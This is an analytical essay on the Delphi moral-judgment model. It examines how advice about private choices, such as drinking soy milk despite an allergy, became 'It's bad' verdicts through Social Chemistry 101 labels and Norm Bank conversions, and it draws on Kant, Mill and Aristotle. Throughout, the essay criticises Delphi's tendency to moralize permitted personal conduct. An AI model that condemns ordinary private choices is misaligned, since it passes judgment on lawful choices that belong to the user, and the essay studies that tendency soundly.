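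Daniel Muñoz accepts that people can release themselves from duties to themselves. He argues that we have the same basic rights against ourselves as against others, but that we waive them by freely choosing to do what they forbid, a bit like a patient who consents to an operation. These rights are therefore real but very hard to violate. Schofield answers that a duty is supposed to bind you whatever you decide, and a duty you can drop at will doesn't do that.

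On Schofield's view, the person who is ill an hour after drinking the soy milk might have a legitimate complaint against their earlier self. On Muñoz's, someone who knew the risk and drank it anyway has normally done themselves no wrong. The philosopher Kanygina adds that a release has to be autonomous, so the answer depends on the drinker's state of mind. In her example, a diabetic called Linda craves a cake and tells herself that a piece or two can't hurt, although she knows the risks. Kanygina thinks Linda's guilt afterward is appropriate, because a decision made out of weakness and negligence doesn't validly waive her duty to look after herself.

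Linda is the closest case in this literature to Delphi's soy milk drinker, but Kanygina's verdict relies on details that Delphi never received. The input mentioned an allergy but not its severity, or whether the person drank the milk by mistake, in a moment of weakness or after thinking it over.

### Kant on gluttony and Aristotle on temperance

Immanuel Kant, the most famous defender of duties to oneself, saw the problem of release long before Singer did. Many of his followers answer it by separating duties that resemble contracts, which can be cancelled as a creditor cancels a debt, from duties to care about and respect what matters. They put duties to oneself in the second group, because you can't cancel the importance of your own humanity. Jens Timmermann even claims, in *Kantian Duties to the Self Explained and Defended*, that morality makes no sense without duties to the self.

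*Kant on Eating and Drinking* quotes a passage in which Kant condemns drunkenness and gluttony as violations of a duty to oneself. He writes that a drunk person is "like a mere animal" and that someone stuffed with food temporarily can't do anything that takes skill and deliberation. He doesn't specify how much food or drink is too much.

Kant objects to gluttony because it impairs one's rational powers, not because it causes illness, so his view supports Delphi less than it first appears to. In his lectures he even claims that duties to oneself have nothing to do with well-being. An allergic rash is unpleasant but leaves a person able to reason, so his argument wouldn't apply to it. He might object more to a large, harmless lunch that left someone too sleepy to think.

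Kant's list of other duties to oneself is strange. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Obligations to Oneself*, it includes avoiding avarice and servility, and under servility Kant mentions begging, flattering, whining and falling into poverty. A model that followed the list would condemn a good deal of private conduct. Some of Kant's conclusions are hard to accept today, which is a reason to be cautious about his list but doesn't refute the idea behind it. His concern for self-respect still has wide appeal. Delphi agreed with the statement that you shouldn't take a negative view of yourself, and a Kantian could accept that as a moral judgment, not only as advice for a happier life.

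Virtue ethics, which judges character more than single acts, offers another way to criticize self-regarding conduct. Aristotle counted temperance as a virtue, and the temperate person enjoys food, drink and sex in the right amount without craving more. On this view, someone who gorges every night has a fault of character even if nobody else suffers for it. Aristotle was asking how to live well and did not separate moral reasons from other reasons as modern writers do, so he might have found it odd to ask whether gluttony is immoral or merely unwise. He did hold that nobody can do themselves an injustice, since they suffer the harm voluntarily.

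Talat and colleagues can exclude self-regarding conduct from ethics only if "ethics" means what we owe to other people. Kantians, virtue ethicists and many utilitarians would reject that exclusion as a general claim, but their views give Delphi's verdict limited support. Kant would need to know whether the drinker lost the use of reason, and Aristotle whether this was a habit. Only a utilitarian who counts any avoidable harm as wrong could reach "It's bad" from the input alone, and only by assuming that the pleasure of the drink didn't outweigh the reaction.

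### The researchers' broad definition of morality

Delphi's makers could also have defended the model by saying that they used the word "moral" broadly. In their 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues define morality as socially constructed expectations about "acceptability and preference." On that definition, a judgment can be moral without being about duties or wrongdoing. People expect someone with an allergy to avoid what makes them ill, and that expectation could belong to morality along with the rule against stealing.

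The researchers evidently knew they were including such advice. In 2021 they listed the verdict on milk and lactose intolerance as a proper answer about "general life know-hows." They presented it as a strength, alongside answers about cultural conventions, such as what to wear to a funeral, and scientific knowledge, such as the danger of mixing bleach with ammonia.

This approach has some merit. People don't sort their everyday judgments by kind before voicing them, and any machine that deals with people would need to identify what is rude or dangerous as well as what is wrong. Sorting the data would also have required a theory of where morality ends, and the disagreement between Mill and Kant shows that no neutral one was available.

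But the definition makes Delphi's results harder to interpret. In 2022 Jiang and colleagues compared Delphi's 92.8% accuracy with GPT-3's 60.2%, and attributed GPT-3's score to a lack of moral sense. If the test includes know-how, a model can also lose points for knowing too little about digestion to say who should avoid milk. The two percentages don't separate moral errors from gaps in practical knowledge, so we can't tell how much of the difference is about morality.

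The broad definition is also a poor fit for Rawls's method, which was meant for *moral* judgments. If the data include health tips and etiquette, some of the patterns in them won't be moral principles. For example, a researcher might find a strong pattern of disapproval toward self-harm but be unable to tell whether people think it is wrong or just worry about those who do it.

The researchers also applied the definition unevenly. They accepted eating apples as discretionary because it has no strong moral implications, which relies on the narrow sense of "moral." By the same reasoning, drinking milk with lactose intolerance should have been discretionary too, since it is a bad idea without strong moral implications. But Delphi put it in the bad class, and the researchers approved. One pair of examples can't show whether this pattern was general, but if it was, Delphi would have treated healthy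 choices as optional and unhealthy ones as offenses.

The word "preference" is also a problem. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues listed as an open question how a moral reasoning system could distinguish generally accepted norms from personal preferences. Much of the complaint about private choices concerns this distinction, and a definition of morality that already includes preferences makes it harder to draw. In 2022 they replied to several objections, including two they attribute to Talat and colleagues, but none of those replies addresses the mixing of advice and morality.

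Calling Delphi a model of social acceptability would have helped, though even that wouldn't quite fit the soy milk example. A person who drinks it alone at home may be foolish, but hardly anyone would find it socially unacceptable.

### Junk food, a day in bed and a bet

For most adults, eating a single cheeseburger is a personal matter, while living on them is a prudential one, and a doctor who tells a patient "you shouldn't eat this every day" is giving advice. Schofield's argument about smoking would extend to the diet, since the person with heart disease at sixty has to live with what the thirty-year-old ate, but it hardly applies to one burger. Aristotle would also look at the habit. Kant would object to the burger only if it left the eater too full to think, and Mill would not call either the burger or the diet immoral unless it left the eater unable to care for dependents. The meal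 more easily becomes a moral question for reasons unrelated to the eater's health, such as the treatment of the cow.

A day in bed is harder to classify from a short description. On a free Saturday it is clearly a personal matter, and for someone with the flu it's good sense. On a working day it may leave colleagues to cover a shift, and then the moral fault is letting them down, just as it would be if the person had spent the day running a marathon. Mill's opponent in *On Liberty* lists idleness among the vices that society might repress, but he means a way of life rather than one lazy morning. The strongest case for a duty to get up probably comes from other people's needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lifeguard who swims laps to develop a talent for the good of others. Staying in bed all season would put swimmers at risk, but skipping a single practice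 probably wouldn't.

Gambling shows most clearly how the same act can call for advice in one case and moral judgment in another. Suppose a man with no dependents and no debts bets $200 that he can afford to lose. On Mill's view this is his own affair. It may be unwise, since the odds favor the house, and a friend may tell him so. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill holds that the law must tolerate gambling, although he can't decide whether it should also tolerate people who run gambling houses. If the man can't stop, a virtue ethicist would see a failing of character, and Kanygina might doubt that his choice is free enough to release him from what he owes himself. Neither would have much to say about an occasional bet.

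Now suppose the $200 is the family's rent. Mill thinks a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family or pay his debts deserves moral blame and perhaps punishment, but for failing his family and creditors, not for the extravagance. Mill adds that the man would be just as guilty if he had put the money into "the most prudent investment." By that reasoning, a father who secretly moves the rent money into a sensible pension fund wrongs his family in the same way as one who bets it on a horse. The gambler is just as guilty if the horse wins, because he still risked his family's home.

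## How advice became a verdict of "bad" in the training data

Most of the Commonsense Norm Bank, Delphi's training data, comes from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset with a field where crowdworkers could mark a rule of thumb as advice. Jiang and colleagues did not use that field when they trained Delphi, so a tip about someone's own good could end up in the same class as a rule against cruelty.

### Rules of thumb and their categories

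In 2020, Maxwell Forbes and colleagues published Social Chemistry 101, which has 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 everyday situations. Crowdworkers wrote the rules after reading short descriptions of the situations, taken from sources such as Reddit and an advice column.

A worker then split each rule into a judgment and an action. "It's rude to run the blender at 5am" became "it's rude" and "running the blender at 5am." The worker also answered a series of questions about the rule, and the answers are its 12 attributes.

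The copy of the dataset on the website Hugging Face, *social chemestry 101*, has a field for the categories workers gave each rule. They could choose one or more of morality-ethics, social-norms, advice and description. The field has 15 different values, which is the number of ways to pick at least one of four categories. One worker marked "It's wrong not to get your children haircuts" as both a social norm and advice.

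Advice is close to what psychologists call prudential judgment, but it is broader, since people also advise each other on how to treat a spouse or a neighbor.

Workers also estimated how many people would agree with the rule and how strong the social pressure was for or against the action, and they recorded whether the action was legal. They could link the rule to one or more "moral foundations," which are broad themes such as care, fairness and loyalty. They gave the action a separate moral score from −2 to 2, so a worker could call a rule advice and still score the action as morally bad.

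Crowdworkers picked each rule's category from a list, and their choices aren't always convincing. One worker filed "You should never date someone you do not have a preference for" under morality, while another filed a rule against doing things that make people lose trust in you under advice. Many readers would swap them. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of datasets in this field, lists the heavy reliance on laypeople to apply complex theoretical concepts among the field's problems. This seems like a good example, since philosophers have argued for centuries about where morality ends.

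Usually only one worker chose a rule's category and moral score. The dataset has about 365,000 sets of attributes for its 292,000 rules, so at least three-quarters of the rules have only one set. The main exception is a group of 400 rules, each labeled by 50 annotators, which *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) later used to study language models. For most of the other rules, nobody can tell whether a second worker would have chosen the same category or moral score.

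Jiang and colleagues don't report how many of the rules were advice. The first records in the Hugging Face copy include all four categories, but these records all come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have treated someone badly, so their proportions would be a poor guide to the rest of the dataset, especially for private choices.

### What the Norm Bank kept

To build the free-form examples, Jiang and colleagues took four things from each Social Chemistry record:

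- The action became the input.
- The situation became optional background.
- The moral score became the class.
- The worker's judgment, such as "it's rude," became the open-text judgment.

Delphi's developers also used the complete rule to make yes/no examples. The fields they list do not include the category, the moral foundations or the social pressure.

The researchers could have used the category earlier to remove advice before training. But they describe no such step, and the training examples they printed suggest that a lot of advice remained. These include the statements that it's good to be a healthy weight for your height, that it's good to learn tricks to write faster, and that you should always enjoy the fall before winter comes. All three are labeled "I agree." The paper doesn't give their categories, but they are very likely advice.

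Some Social Chemistry rules were left out of the training data. Workers marked each action as something a person either does or experiences, and they gave no moral score to experiences, such as feeling hurt when a friend criticizes your work. Without a score, those rules could not supply a class. Workers could also flag a rule as badly written. "Don't be greedy" has this flag, probably because it doesn't divide into a judgment and an action. These exclusions had practical reasons and would have affected moral rules as well as advice.

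### One piece of advice, six training examples

In one real example of the conversion, a worker responded to the situation "changing the passwords to my streaming services" with the rule "It's good to keep your online accounts secure." The rule is almost purely self-regarding, at least if nobody else uses the accounts.

A different worker, recorded under a separate ID number, broke the rule down. This worker marked it as advice, chose no moral foundation, noted some social pressure in favor of the action, and entered 0 for the moral score. These answers are sensible. Keeping your accounts secure is a good idea and people expect it of you, but it has no particular moral weight.

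The table shows how this record would look in the Norm Bank. The record is real, but its wordings are reconstructed from the patterns Jiang and colleagues describe.

| Form | Input | Class | Open-text judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Keeping your online accounts secure | 0 | It's good |
| Question | Is keeping your online accounts secure a good behavior? | 0 | It's good |
| Action with situation | Keeping your online accounts secure, when changing the passwords to my streaming services | 0 | It's good |
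| Question with situation | Is keeping your online accounts secure ok, given changing the passwords to my streaming services? | 0 | It's good |
| Rule | It's good to keep your online accounts secure | Agree | Yes, it's good |
| Reversed rule | It's bad to keep your online accounts secure | Disagree | No, it's good |

The size of the Norm Bank fits this pattern. Its 971,620 free-form examples from Social Chemistry divide evenly by four, as do the separate counts for training, validation and testing, which gives 242,905 actions. The 477,514 yes/no examples would come from 238,757 rules, each in an original and a reversed version. Similar calculations for the other sources suggest that the 1.7 million "judgments" come from only about 320,000 labeled actions and comparisons, and the rest are rewordings. If a worker judged somebody's diet oddly, Delphi would have trained on that judgment about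 six times.

The reversal in the last row changes the judgment but not the action, so "it's good to keep your accounts secure" never becomes "it's bad to leave your accounts insecure." The reversal is therefore less worrying than it looks, because praise for a healthy choice does not automatically produce a condemnation of the unhealthy one.

This record was classed as discretionary, as a defender of private choices would want. The phrase "It's good" sounds more approving than the class because the two came from different questions. The phrase restates the rule, and the class is the second worker's moral score. Delphi produced the same combination, class 0 and "It's good," for an input about a vegan drinking soy milk.

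A worker wrote another piece of advice, "It is bad to constantly be complaining," about a situation in which someone tells a person with hurt feelings that their own complaining online is probably the cause. Again a second worker marked the rule as advice and chose no moral foundation, but this time the moral score was −1. In the Norm Bank, "complaining constantly" would have the class −1 and the phrase "It's bad," the same answer Delphi gave for drinking soy milk with an allergy. Complaining isn't purely self-regarding, since other people have to listen to it. But the advice label and the lack of a moral foundation suggest that the second worker saw the rule as something other than morality, and Delphi received neither of those answers.

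The same happened to a rule that you shouldn't expect your kids to view you as a hero. The worker called it advice, presumably meaning that a parent who expects this will be disappointed, but the moral score is again −1.

The Norm Bank is only partly to blame, because the workers themselves gave these actions a negative moral score when they could have entered 0. They may have meant it, since a person can consider constant complaining a minor moral fault and still regard the rule against it as advice. Or they may have read the scale as a general question about good and bad. Keeping the category attached would at least have let a researcher pull out the advice with negative scores and check it. The category was dropped, so Delphi could learn the difference between the two kinds of "bad" only from the wording of the phrase.

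### How situations and questions changed the meaning

Jiang and colleagues added situations to the actions because they wanted Delphi to respond to context. An experiment with a smaller version of the model supported this choice. They trained one copy on the simplest 7% of the data, where the actions had no added circumstances, and another on a random 1% that mixed simple and complicated examples. The second copy did better, even though it was trained on about a seventh as much data.

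However, the situations can mislead a reader of the training data. The man's anger at his girlfriend makes the label "It's bad" for smoking cigarettes look like a judgment of the smoking as part of a quarrel. But if the label followed the usual pattern, the situation only prompted the rule, and the worker who wrote it was making a general statement about smoking. The Norm Bank would then also contain "smoking cigarettes" alone with the same label. The label on wasting time, which comes with a situation about someone who started to practice because he didn't think he was good enough, probably has the same origin.

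That makes these labels better evidence that crowdworkers disapproved of private conduct in general, but not that their disapproval was moral, since a doctor would also say "It's bad to smoke" as health advice.

The questions caused a more serious problem. Jiang and colleagues turned actions into questions with templates that used different words for approval. Some published examples ask whether an action is "ok" or "good." Others ask whether it is "moral," "an ethical behavior" or acceptable "from a moral perspective." The choice of words seems unrelated to the subject. One question asks whether using a truck when moving is "a moral behavior," and the label is "It's okay."

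In one training example, the question is whether buying the most expensive thing in the store is ok from a moral perspective, and the label is "It's bad." A worker probably wrote a rule along the lines of "it's bad to buy the most expensive thing in the store," which is ordinary advice about money, and a program later paired it with a question from a template that supplied the word "moral." If so, nobody judged the morality of the purchase, although the example reads as if someone had.

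Advice most plainly became a moral verdict here. The missing category only left the kind of judgment unspecified, but a question of this form labeled advice as a moral judgment. It also trained Delphi to answer questions about ethics with "It's bad" when the issue was thrift. Only some of the training questions used the word "moral," and the papers don't give the proportion. But those questions would have made it harder for the model to distinguish questions about morality from questions about prudence, even when a user made clear which one they meant.

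### The other datasets

Social Chemistry supplied 83% of the free-form examples and all of the yes/no examples, so it accounts for about 87% of the whole Norm Bank.

| Source | Examples | Share of Norm Bank | Possible labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry, free-form | 971,620 | 58.2% | Good, discretionary, bad |
| Social Chemistry, yes/no | 477,514 | 28.6% | Agree, disagree |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | 8.6% | Good, bad |
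| Scruples | 28,296 | 1.7% | First or second action |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | 1.7% | Good, bad |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | 1.3% | Good, bad |

Only the source in the first row has a discretionary class. Examples about private choices from the other sources could not be labeled "that's up to you."

Moral Stories depends more on Social Chemistry than the table shows. Crowdworkers were given a norm from Social Chemistry and wrote a short story around it. Each story includes a situation, an intention, a "moral" action that follows the norm, an "immoral" action that breaks it, and the consequences of each action. If we count these stories, about 95% of the Norm Bank comes directly or indirectly from Social Chemistry.

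This design could turn advice into morality by itself. In an invented example, the norm is "you should get enough sleep." The writer has to supply an immoral action, so a character stays up until four playing video games. Jiang and colleagues put every immoral action in the class "bad", so the late night would get a −1 although the writer had judged only that it broke the norm, and nobody had judged it wrong. Whether this happened in practice depends on which norms Moral Stories included. If it left out advice, the problem would be much smaller, though it would still arise for any private choice that a worker had filed under morality.

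The Norm Bank also leaves out the norm for these actions. Delphi received the action alone, with the situation, or with both the situation and the intention. The example about the boy who asks his father for cookies looks like a Moral Stories item, and its norm may well have been about asking before you take something. Without the norm, the label "It's good" reads like an endorsement of cookies.

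In a more awkward example of the same type, Chloe leaves her partner because he keeps chewing loudly after she has told him she doesn't like it. The label is "It's bad." Leaving affects her partner, so the choice isn't self-regarding, but whom to live with is a very personal decision. Many people would say that Chloe can leave for any reason she likes, but Moral Stories had no label for that opinion.

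ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, made up little more than 1% of the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues used only its one- or two-sentence scenarios about everyday conduct, in which a narrator describes something they did. Hendrycks's team chose cases that people agree on and left out dilemmas such as mercy killing.

A case can be uncontroversial without being about morality. Almost everybody agrees that you shouldn't drink something you are allergic to, so a scenario about the soy milk could easily have passed this test. Contested cases are the most likely to fail it, including private choices that some people condemn and others consider nobody's business. Those cases would have given Delphi examples of disagreement about where morality stops.

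The phrases for ETHICS and Moral Stories are also less informative. Jiang and colleagues generated them from the class, and for ETHICS they drew them from a list they had written themselves. No worker wrote "it's dangerous" or "it's unwise" about a particular scenario, so a foolish risk and a cruel joke could get the same phrase by chance.

Delphi+, the retrained version, also learned from queries to the public demo. Jiang and colleagues selected about 78,000 of these and showed them to annotators with Delphi's answers, which the annotators had to correct if they thought they were wrong. At least three people checked each query, and the researchers kept conflicting labels to reflect different opinions, which is an improvement on one worker per rule. But an answer of "It's bad" to a private choice stayed unless an annotator objected, and someone who thought the choice was unwise would have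 had little reason to object.

### What the three classes leave out

Delphi gave mixing bleach with ammonia a class of −1, the same as helping a friend with stolen money. Only the word "dangerous" marks the bleach verdict as a safety warning, so anyone who uses only the class can't tell that the two verdicts differ in kind.

Programs are more likely than people to use only the class. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used Delphi to choose between possible continuations of a story. They subtracted its score for the bad class from its score for the good class and favored the continuations with the highest results. In a setup like this, a character who risks her own health could count against a story in the same way as a character who robs a bank, because the calculation leaves out the phrase that might have distinguished them.

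Converting the scores to classes also removed information about how bad something was. Social Chemistry has two negative scores. Workers gave −2 to hurting your significant other and to saying racist things, and −1 to complaining constantly. The Norm Bank has only one bad class, so presumably both scores became −1. Most users of Delphi would not have known that workers could rate something as only slightly bad.

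The Norm Bank also left out Social Chemistry's separate score for social pressure, which could then be conveyed only through wording. In Social Chemistry, the rule that you should always pay your bills has a moral score of 0 but the highest possible score for social pressure, so the worker apparently distinguished what people expect from what is morally good. Much disapproval of private conduct may also reflect expectations rather than moral judgment. People who frown on a neighbor for sleeping until noon don't necessarily think he is doing wrong.

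In a separate test of GPT-3, Jiang and colleagues described the negative class as "bad/unethical/immoral/etc." and the neutral one as "okay/fine/expected/etc." GPT-3 then had to pick the most probable description for each action. For the soy milk, "bad" is a reasonable description and "immoral" isn't, but the researchers put both in the same option, as if they were synonyms.

Using three classes was practical because the researchers needed a scheme that fit every source, and few of Delphi's training examples outside Social Chemistry had labels finer than good and bad. Three classes also make the results easy to score. But Social Chemistry made up nearly nine-tenths of the data and already included finer information. The researchers could have kept the category as an extra output for those examples and left it blank for the others.

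### What the accuracy figures measure

Jiang and colleagues scored Delphi in several ways, and the results differ a good deal. These are the 2022 figures for validation examples that the model had not trained on:

| What counts as correct | Free-form | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|
| Same class out of three | 80.4% | Not applicable |
| Same class out of two | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| Phrase with the same polarity | 94.6% | 98.1% |
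| Phrase that human raters find plausible | 91.2% | 94.3% |

In 2021, *Delphi* had reported slightly higher figures for two of these measures, with 94.5% for two classes in the free-form mode and 92.1% for the human ratings.

Delphi's headline figure of 92.8% appears to be the average of the two human ratings in the bottom row. GPT-3's 60.2% works out as the average of two automatic class scores, because the researchers did not collect human ratings for that version of GPT-3. The comparison therefore mixes two measures, though this doesn't inflate Delphi's lead, since its own average on the class scores was higher, at about 95.8%. But when GPT-3 had thirty examples to learn from, human raters gave it an average of 82.8%, so the gap depends heavily on how the researchers prompted GPT-3.

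Delphi scored 80.4% on three classes and 93.5% when Jiang and colleagues merged "good" and "discretionary" into a single positive class, since the line between them is often unclear. This gap is the most interesting result for private choices. The 13.1-point difference comes from examples where Delphi correctly judged an action to be not bad but confused "good" with "discretionary." These examples account for two-thirds of its three-class errors. A model that always judged eating salad and going to bed early to be morally good would lose no points on the two-class measure, even if all the labels were "discretionary."

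The two-class measure does catch one kind of moralizing, because it counts an error when the workers labeled an act discretionary and Delphi called it bad. Such errors made up at most 6.5% of the free-form examples, and the true share must be lower, since that figure also includes cases where Delphi excused something the workers had condemned. By this standard, Delphi was rarely much stricter than its labels.

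However, the model's answers are scored against the labels themselves. Jiang and colleagues set aside part of the Norm Bank for testing, so the test examples came from the same workers, categories and conversions as the training examples. Where a worker gave advice a negative moral score, "bad" counts as correct and "discretionary" as a mistake. Testing on these examples shows whether a model can predict labels it hasn't seen, but not whether the labels were moral judgments.

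The effect could be large. Suppose that 5% of the test examples were advice labeled bad, and that a second model answered "discretionary" to all of these but agreed with Delphi on everything else. If Delphi matched those labels as often as it matched the others, the second model would score about 89% against Delphi's 93.5%. It would seem to have a worse moral sense only because it didn't moralize. The 5% is invented, and the real share is unknown because the test results aren't broken down by category.

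The phrase scores also cannot detect a change from advice to condemnation. For the automatic version, Jiang and colleagues sorted about 1,000 common phrases into positive and negative, and counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side as the label. If the label was "it's unwise" and Delphi answered "it's immoral," both would presumably be negative, so the answer would count as correct.

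Human raters could have missed this change from advice to a verdict of "bad", because they judged whether an answer was plausible. The researchers showed 1,000 answers from each mode to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided. "It's bad" is a plausible thing to say about drinking soy milk with an allergy, so a rater who took it as health advice and a rater who took it as moral criticism could both have approved it. The 91.2% figure shows that people mostly found Delphi's phrases acceptable, but not how they understood them.

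In at least one Social Chemistry record, the class and the phrase conflict. The rule is "It is okay to need space from family," which a worker marked as advice. The judgment is "it's okay," but the moral score for needing space is −1, perhaps because the worker misread the scale. The record is in the part of Social Chemistry that its creators set aside for checking models. If Jiang and colleagues used it in the same way, a model that treated time away from family as a private matter would have been marked wrong on the class and right on the phrase.

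## Whose norms the training data recorded

Many of the situations in Delphi's training data came from the discussion site Reddit, but the model learned the judgments of paid crowdworkers, not those of Reddit users.

### Where the situations came from

For the dataset behind most of the Norm Bank, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, took the situations from four places:

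| Source | Situations | What workers saw | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confessions, a Reddit forum for personal admissions | 32,000 | Title of the post | "I feel threatened by women prettier than me" |
| Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum about who is in the wrong | 30,000 | Title, without the opening question | "not wanting to do household chores" |
| ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence everyday stories | 30,000 | One sentence | "When he got to the assembled class he became very nervous." |
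| Dear Abby, an American advice column | 12,000 | Headline | "Gentle Nudge Has Not Worked to Dislodge Mom From House" |

About 60% of the situations Forbes and colleagues used came from Reddit. On Am I the Asshole?, other users vote on whether the person posting behaved badly, but Forbes and colleagues did not use those votes. A worker given a title about household chores wrote rules for it without seeing the rest of the post or the forum's verdict.

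The mistake is understandable, because a related dataset did use Reddit votes. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) took the longer scenarios in ETHICS from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole? and labeled them by the votes, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. From ETHICS, Delphi used only the short scenarios, which crowdworkers wrote and labeled. Scruples also drew on the forum, but Delphi used the part in which annotators compared pairs of actions, as Talat and colleagues note.

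Reddit still influenced which private choices got judged. People usually post on Am I the Asshole? after a quarrel, so the private habits described there tend to be ones that somebody else objects to, like the smoking that angered one woman's boyfriend. Similarly, Forbes and colleagues picked ROCStories sentences that were likely to mention two people. Someone who eats badly or sleeps late with nobody else involved was more likely to appear in Confessions, where posters often already feel guilty.

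### Who judged them

Jiang and colleagues collected the demographic information that the source datasets had reported. Three of the five had some:

| | Social Chemistry | Moral Stories | Social Bias Inference Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | 55% / 45% | 49% / 48% | 55% / 42% |
| White | 89% | 77% | 82% |
| Black | 7% | 6% | 4% |
| Age | 39% in their thirties | 35% in their thirties | Average 36 |
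| Bachelor's degree | 44% | 42% | Not given |
| Middle class / working class | 47% / 41% | 44% / 38% | Not given |
| Link to the United States | 94% had lived there 10 years or more | 98.5% located there | Not given |

ETHICS and Scruples have no such figures, although Hendrycks and colleagues say that they recruited English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain.

The number of workers matters as much as their background. Only 137 people worked on Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules of thumb, an average of more than 2,000 each if all of them wrote rules. A single worker with strong opinions about thrift or laziness could have written dozens of rules about them, and each would have entered the Norm Bank in several wordings. The great majority of the Norm Bank's 1.7 million examples go back to this small group, so the data reflects the opinions of far fewer people than its size suggests.

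These workers also had to pass a paid test on the guidelines, after which the researchers checked all of their early rules by hand. This screening probably improved the writing, but it favored people who were good at producing the kind of rule the researchers wanted.

### What the instructions asked for

Forbes and colleagues set out to study the norms of English-speaking cultures in North America, but they didn't name a country in their guidelines for writing rules. They asked workers for "cultural expectations," explained as if to a five-year-old who doesn't yet know how the world works. The labeling questions were about the worker's own surroundings, such as how legal the action is "where you live" and how much cultural pressure "you (or those you know)" feel about it. The researchers didn't ask workers to estimate what most Americans consider morally wrong.

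Hendrycks and colleagues told workers to take the point of view of a typical person from the United States only when ranking how pleasant various experiences were, and Delphi's training data did not include those rankings.

Social Chemistry also instructed workers to score each action by picking the option that best matched the judgment expressed in the rule, rather than giving their own opinion. These moral scores became Delphi's classes. Workers who disagreed with a rule could show it only in a separate answer, about how many people would probably agree with the rule.

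A worker who marked the rule against constant complaining as advice and still scored the action −1 did not necessarily see complaining as a moral fault. The rule began "It is bad," and the worker carried that judgment over into the score. Someone following the instructions could hardly have entered 0. The −1 option was also broad, described as "Frowned upon, rude, unkind, bad." A negative class in the Norm Bank therefore mostly reflects the words one person chose when writing the rule.

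Three explanations could account for Delphi's condemnations of private choices. The workers may have seen health, work and thrift as moral matters. The prompts and the task may have drawn disapproval from people who had no strong moral views about those choices. Or Delphi may have generalized from labels about other conduct. All three could be partly true, and their relative importance may differ from one choice to another, such as between smoking and drinking soy milk.

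### Do people moralize health, work and thrift?

Psychologists call it moralization when people come to treat a preference or a health matter as a moral one. Smoking is a standard example. Paul Rozin and Leher Singh, in *The Moralization of Cigarette Smoking* (1999), surveyed three generations of Americans and found that people with stronger moral objections to smoking also tended to find it more disgusting. This suggests that their attitude goes beyond concern about lung cancer. However, smoke also harms bystanders, so people may object to smoking on moral grounds without objecting to what smokers do to themselves.

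The evidence about work is more direct. In *The Moralization of Effort* (2023), Celniker and colleagues ran eight studies with 5,502 participants, covering paid work, personal fitness and charity fundraising. In one scenario, software takes over a man's job but his employer has to keep paying him. He either stays at home or keeps coming in to do work the software could do just as well. People rated the man who kept working as less competent but more moral. The researchers found similar patterns in South Korea and France.

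Tierney and colleagues (2021) tested an older theory that Americans have a distinctively puritan attitude to work. Several of the effects also appeared in other countries, so moral admiration for work doesn't seem to be unique to Americans.

These results make it more plausible that some crowdworkers were making a moral judgment when they wrote that wasting time is bad. But people can admire the man who keeps working without thinking that the one at home did anything wrong. The results on effort and smoking also have little bearing on the soy milk case, since someone who drinks it despite an allergy is careless rather than lazy, and most people don't find soy milk disgusting.

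The evidence on thrift is slight. To explain cultural pressure to the workers, Forbes and colleagues used "Spending money on jewelry if you can't afford it" as an example of something the culture discourages, and reading before bed as an example of something subject to little cultural pressure. The examples show what the researchers expected people to disapprove of, and may have led the workers to expect the same.

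The rules themselves offer some evidence of moralizing. *Social Chemistry 101* prints nine rules about smoking, drawn at random from 451:

- Two are about smoke reaching others: you shouldn't smoke inside, and it's bad to expose people to second-hand smoke.
- One says that smoking is bad "for your health," which is plainly prudential.
- One is simply "It's bad to smoke," with no reason given.
- One says it's *wrong* to pretend to smoke, because smoking is unhealthy and you shouldn't idolize smokers.

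The last of these rules gives a health reason for a moral-sounding verdict, as we would expect from moralization. The other four rules concern warning a coworker, asking someone not to smoke in your car, accepting cigarettes and smoking weed. The sample suggests that workers objected to smoking for several reasons, and that in many of their rules they didn't state which one they had in mind.

Rules about sex are clearer cases. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* quotes "It's wrong to sleep around" and "It's wrong to have weird sexual fantasies," both prompted by posts on Confessions. A fantasy harms nobody and carries no obvious health risk, so it's hard to read the second rule as advice. At least one worker apparently thought that purely private conduct could be wrong, or that other people believe it can be.

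### Did the prompts and the task invite disapproval?

Workers couldn't answer a situation with a plain fact. The guidelines reject "Boats are expensive" as a rule about a husband's dream boat because it contains no judgment. They also reject the finding that people do best on tests after at least seven hours of sleep, because it is encyclopedic knowledge. A worker would have had to rewrite that finding as a judgment, such as "you should sleep well before a test" or "it's bad to stay up late," so the task turned information about health into verdicts before anyone applied a label.

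Imagining an audience of five-year-olds may have made this worse. Adults often call things "bad" or "naughty" in front of young children when they mean dangerous or unhealthy, and they rarely add that other people may choose differently. The guidelines also asked for rules that applied beyond the original situation, which encouraged workers to leave out circumstances that might have excused the person.

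But the judgment the task required didn't have to be negative. Workers often wrote that something was okay or understandable. The confession about feeling threatened by prettier women produced four printed rules. One is that it's bad to feel threatened. The others are that it's normal to feel intimidated, that it's okay for someone to be prettier than you, and that it's normal to compare yourself with others. If workers automatically condemned guilty confessions, more of these rules should have been negative.

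The printed free-form training examples include three condemnations of private choices, and none shows signs of coming from Confessions either. The smoking example reads like a title from Am I the Asshole?, and the situation in the example about wasting time looks like a ROCStories sentence. The example about an expensive purchase has no situation attached. Three examples are too few to settle the matter, but confessional prompts are probably not the whole explanation.

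A situation often had few rules, just under three on average, and the guidelines told workers not to write both a rule and its opposite. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), a study of Am I the Asshole? users, found that many of the forum's situations in the dataset had only a few rules, mostly supporting one side. If the only rule about somebody's habit was that it was bad, Delphi's training data might not have included a reply such as "it's your own business."

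### Did Delphi overgeneralize?

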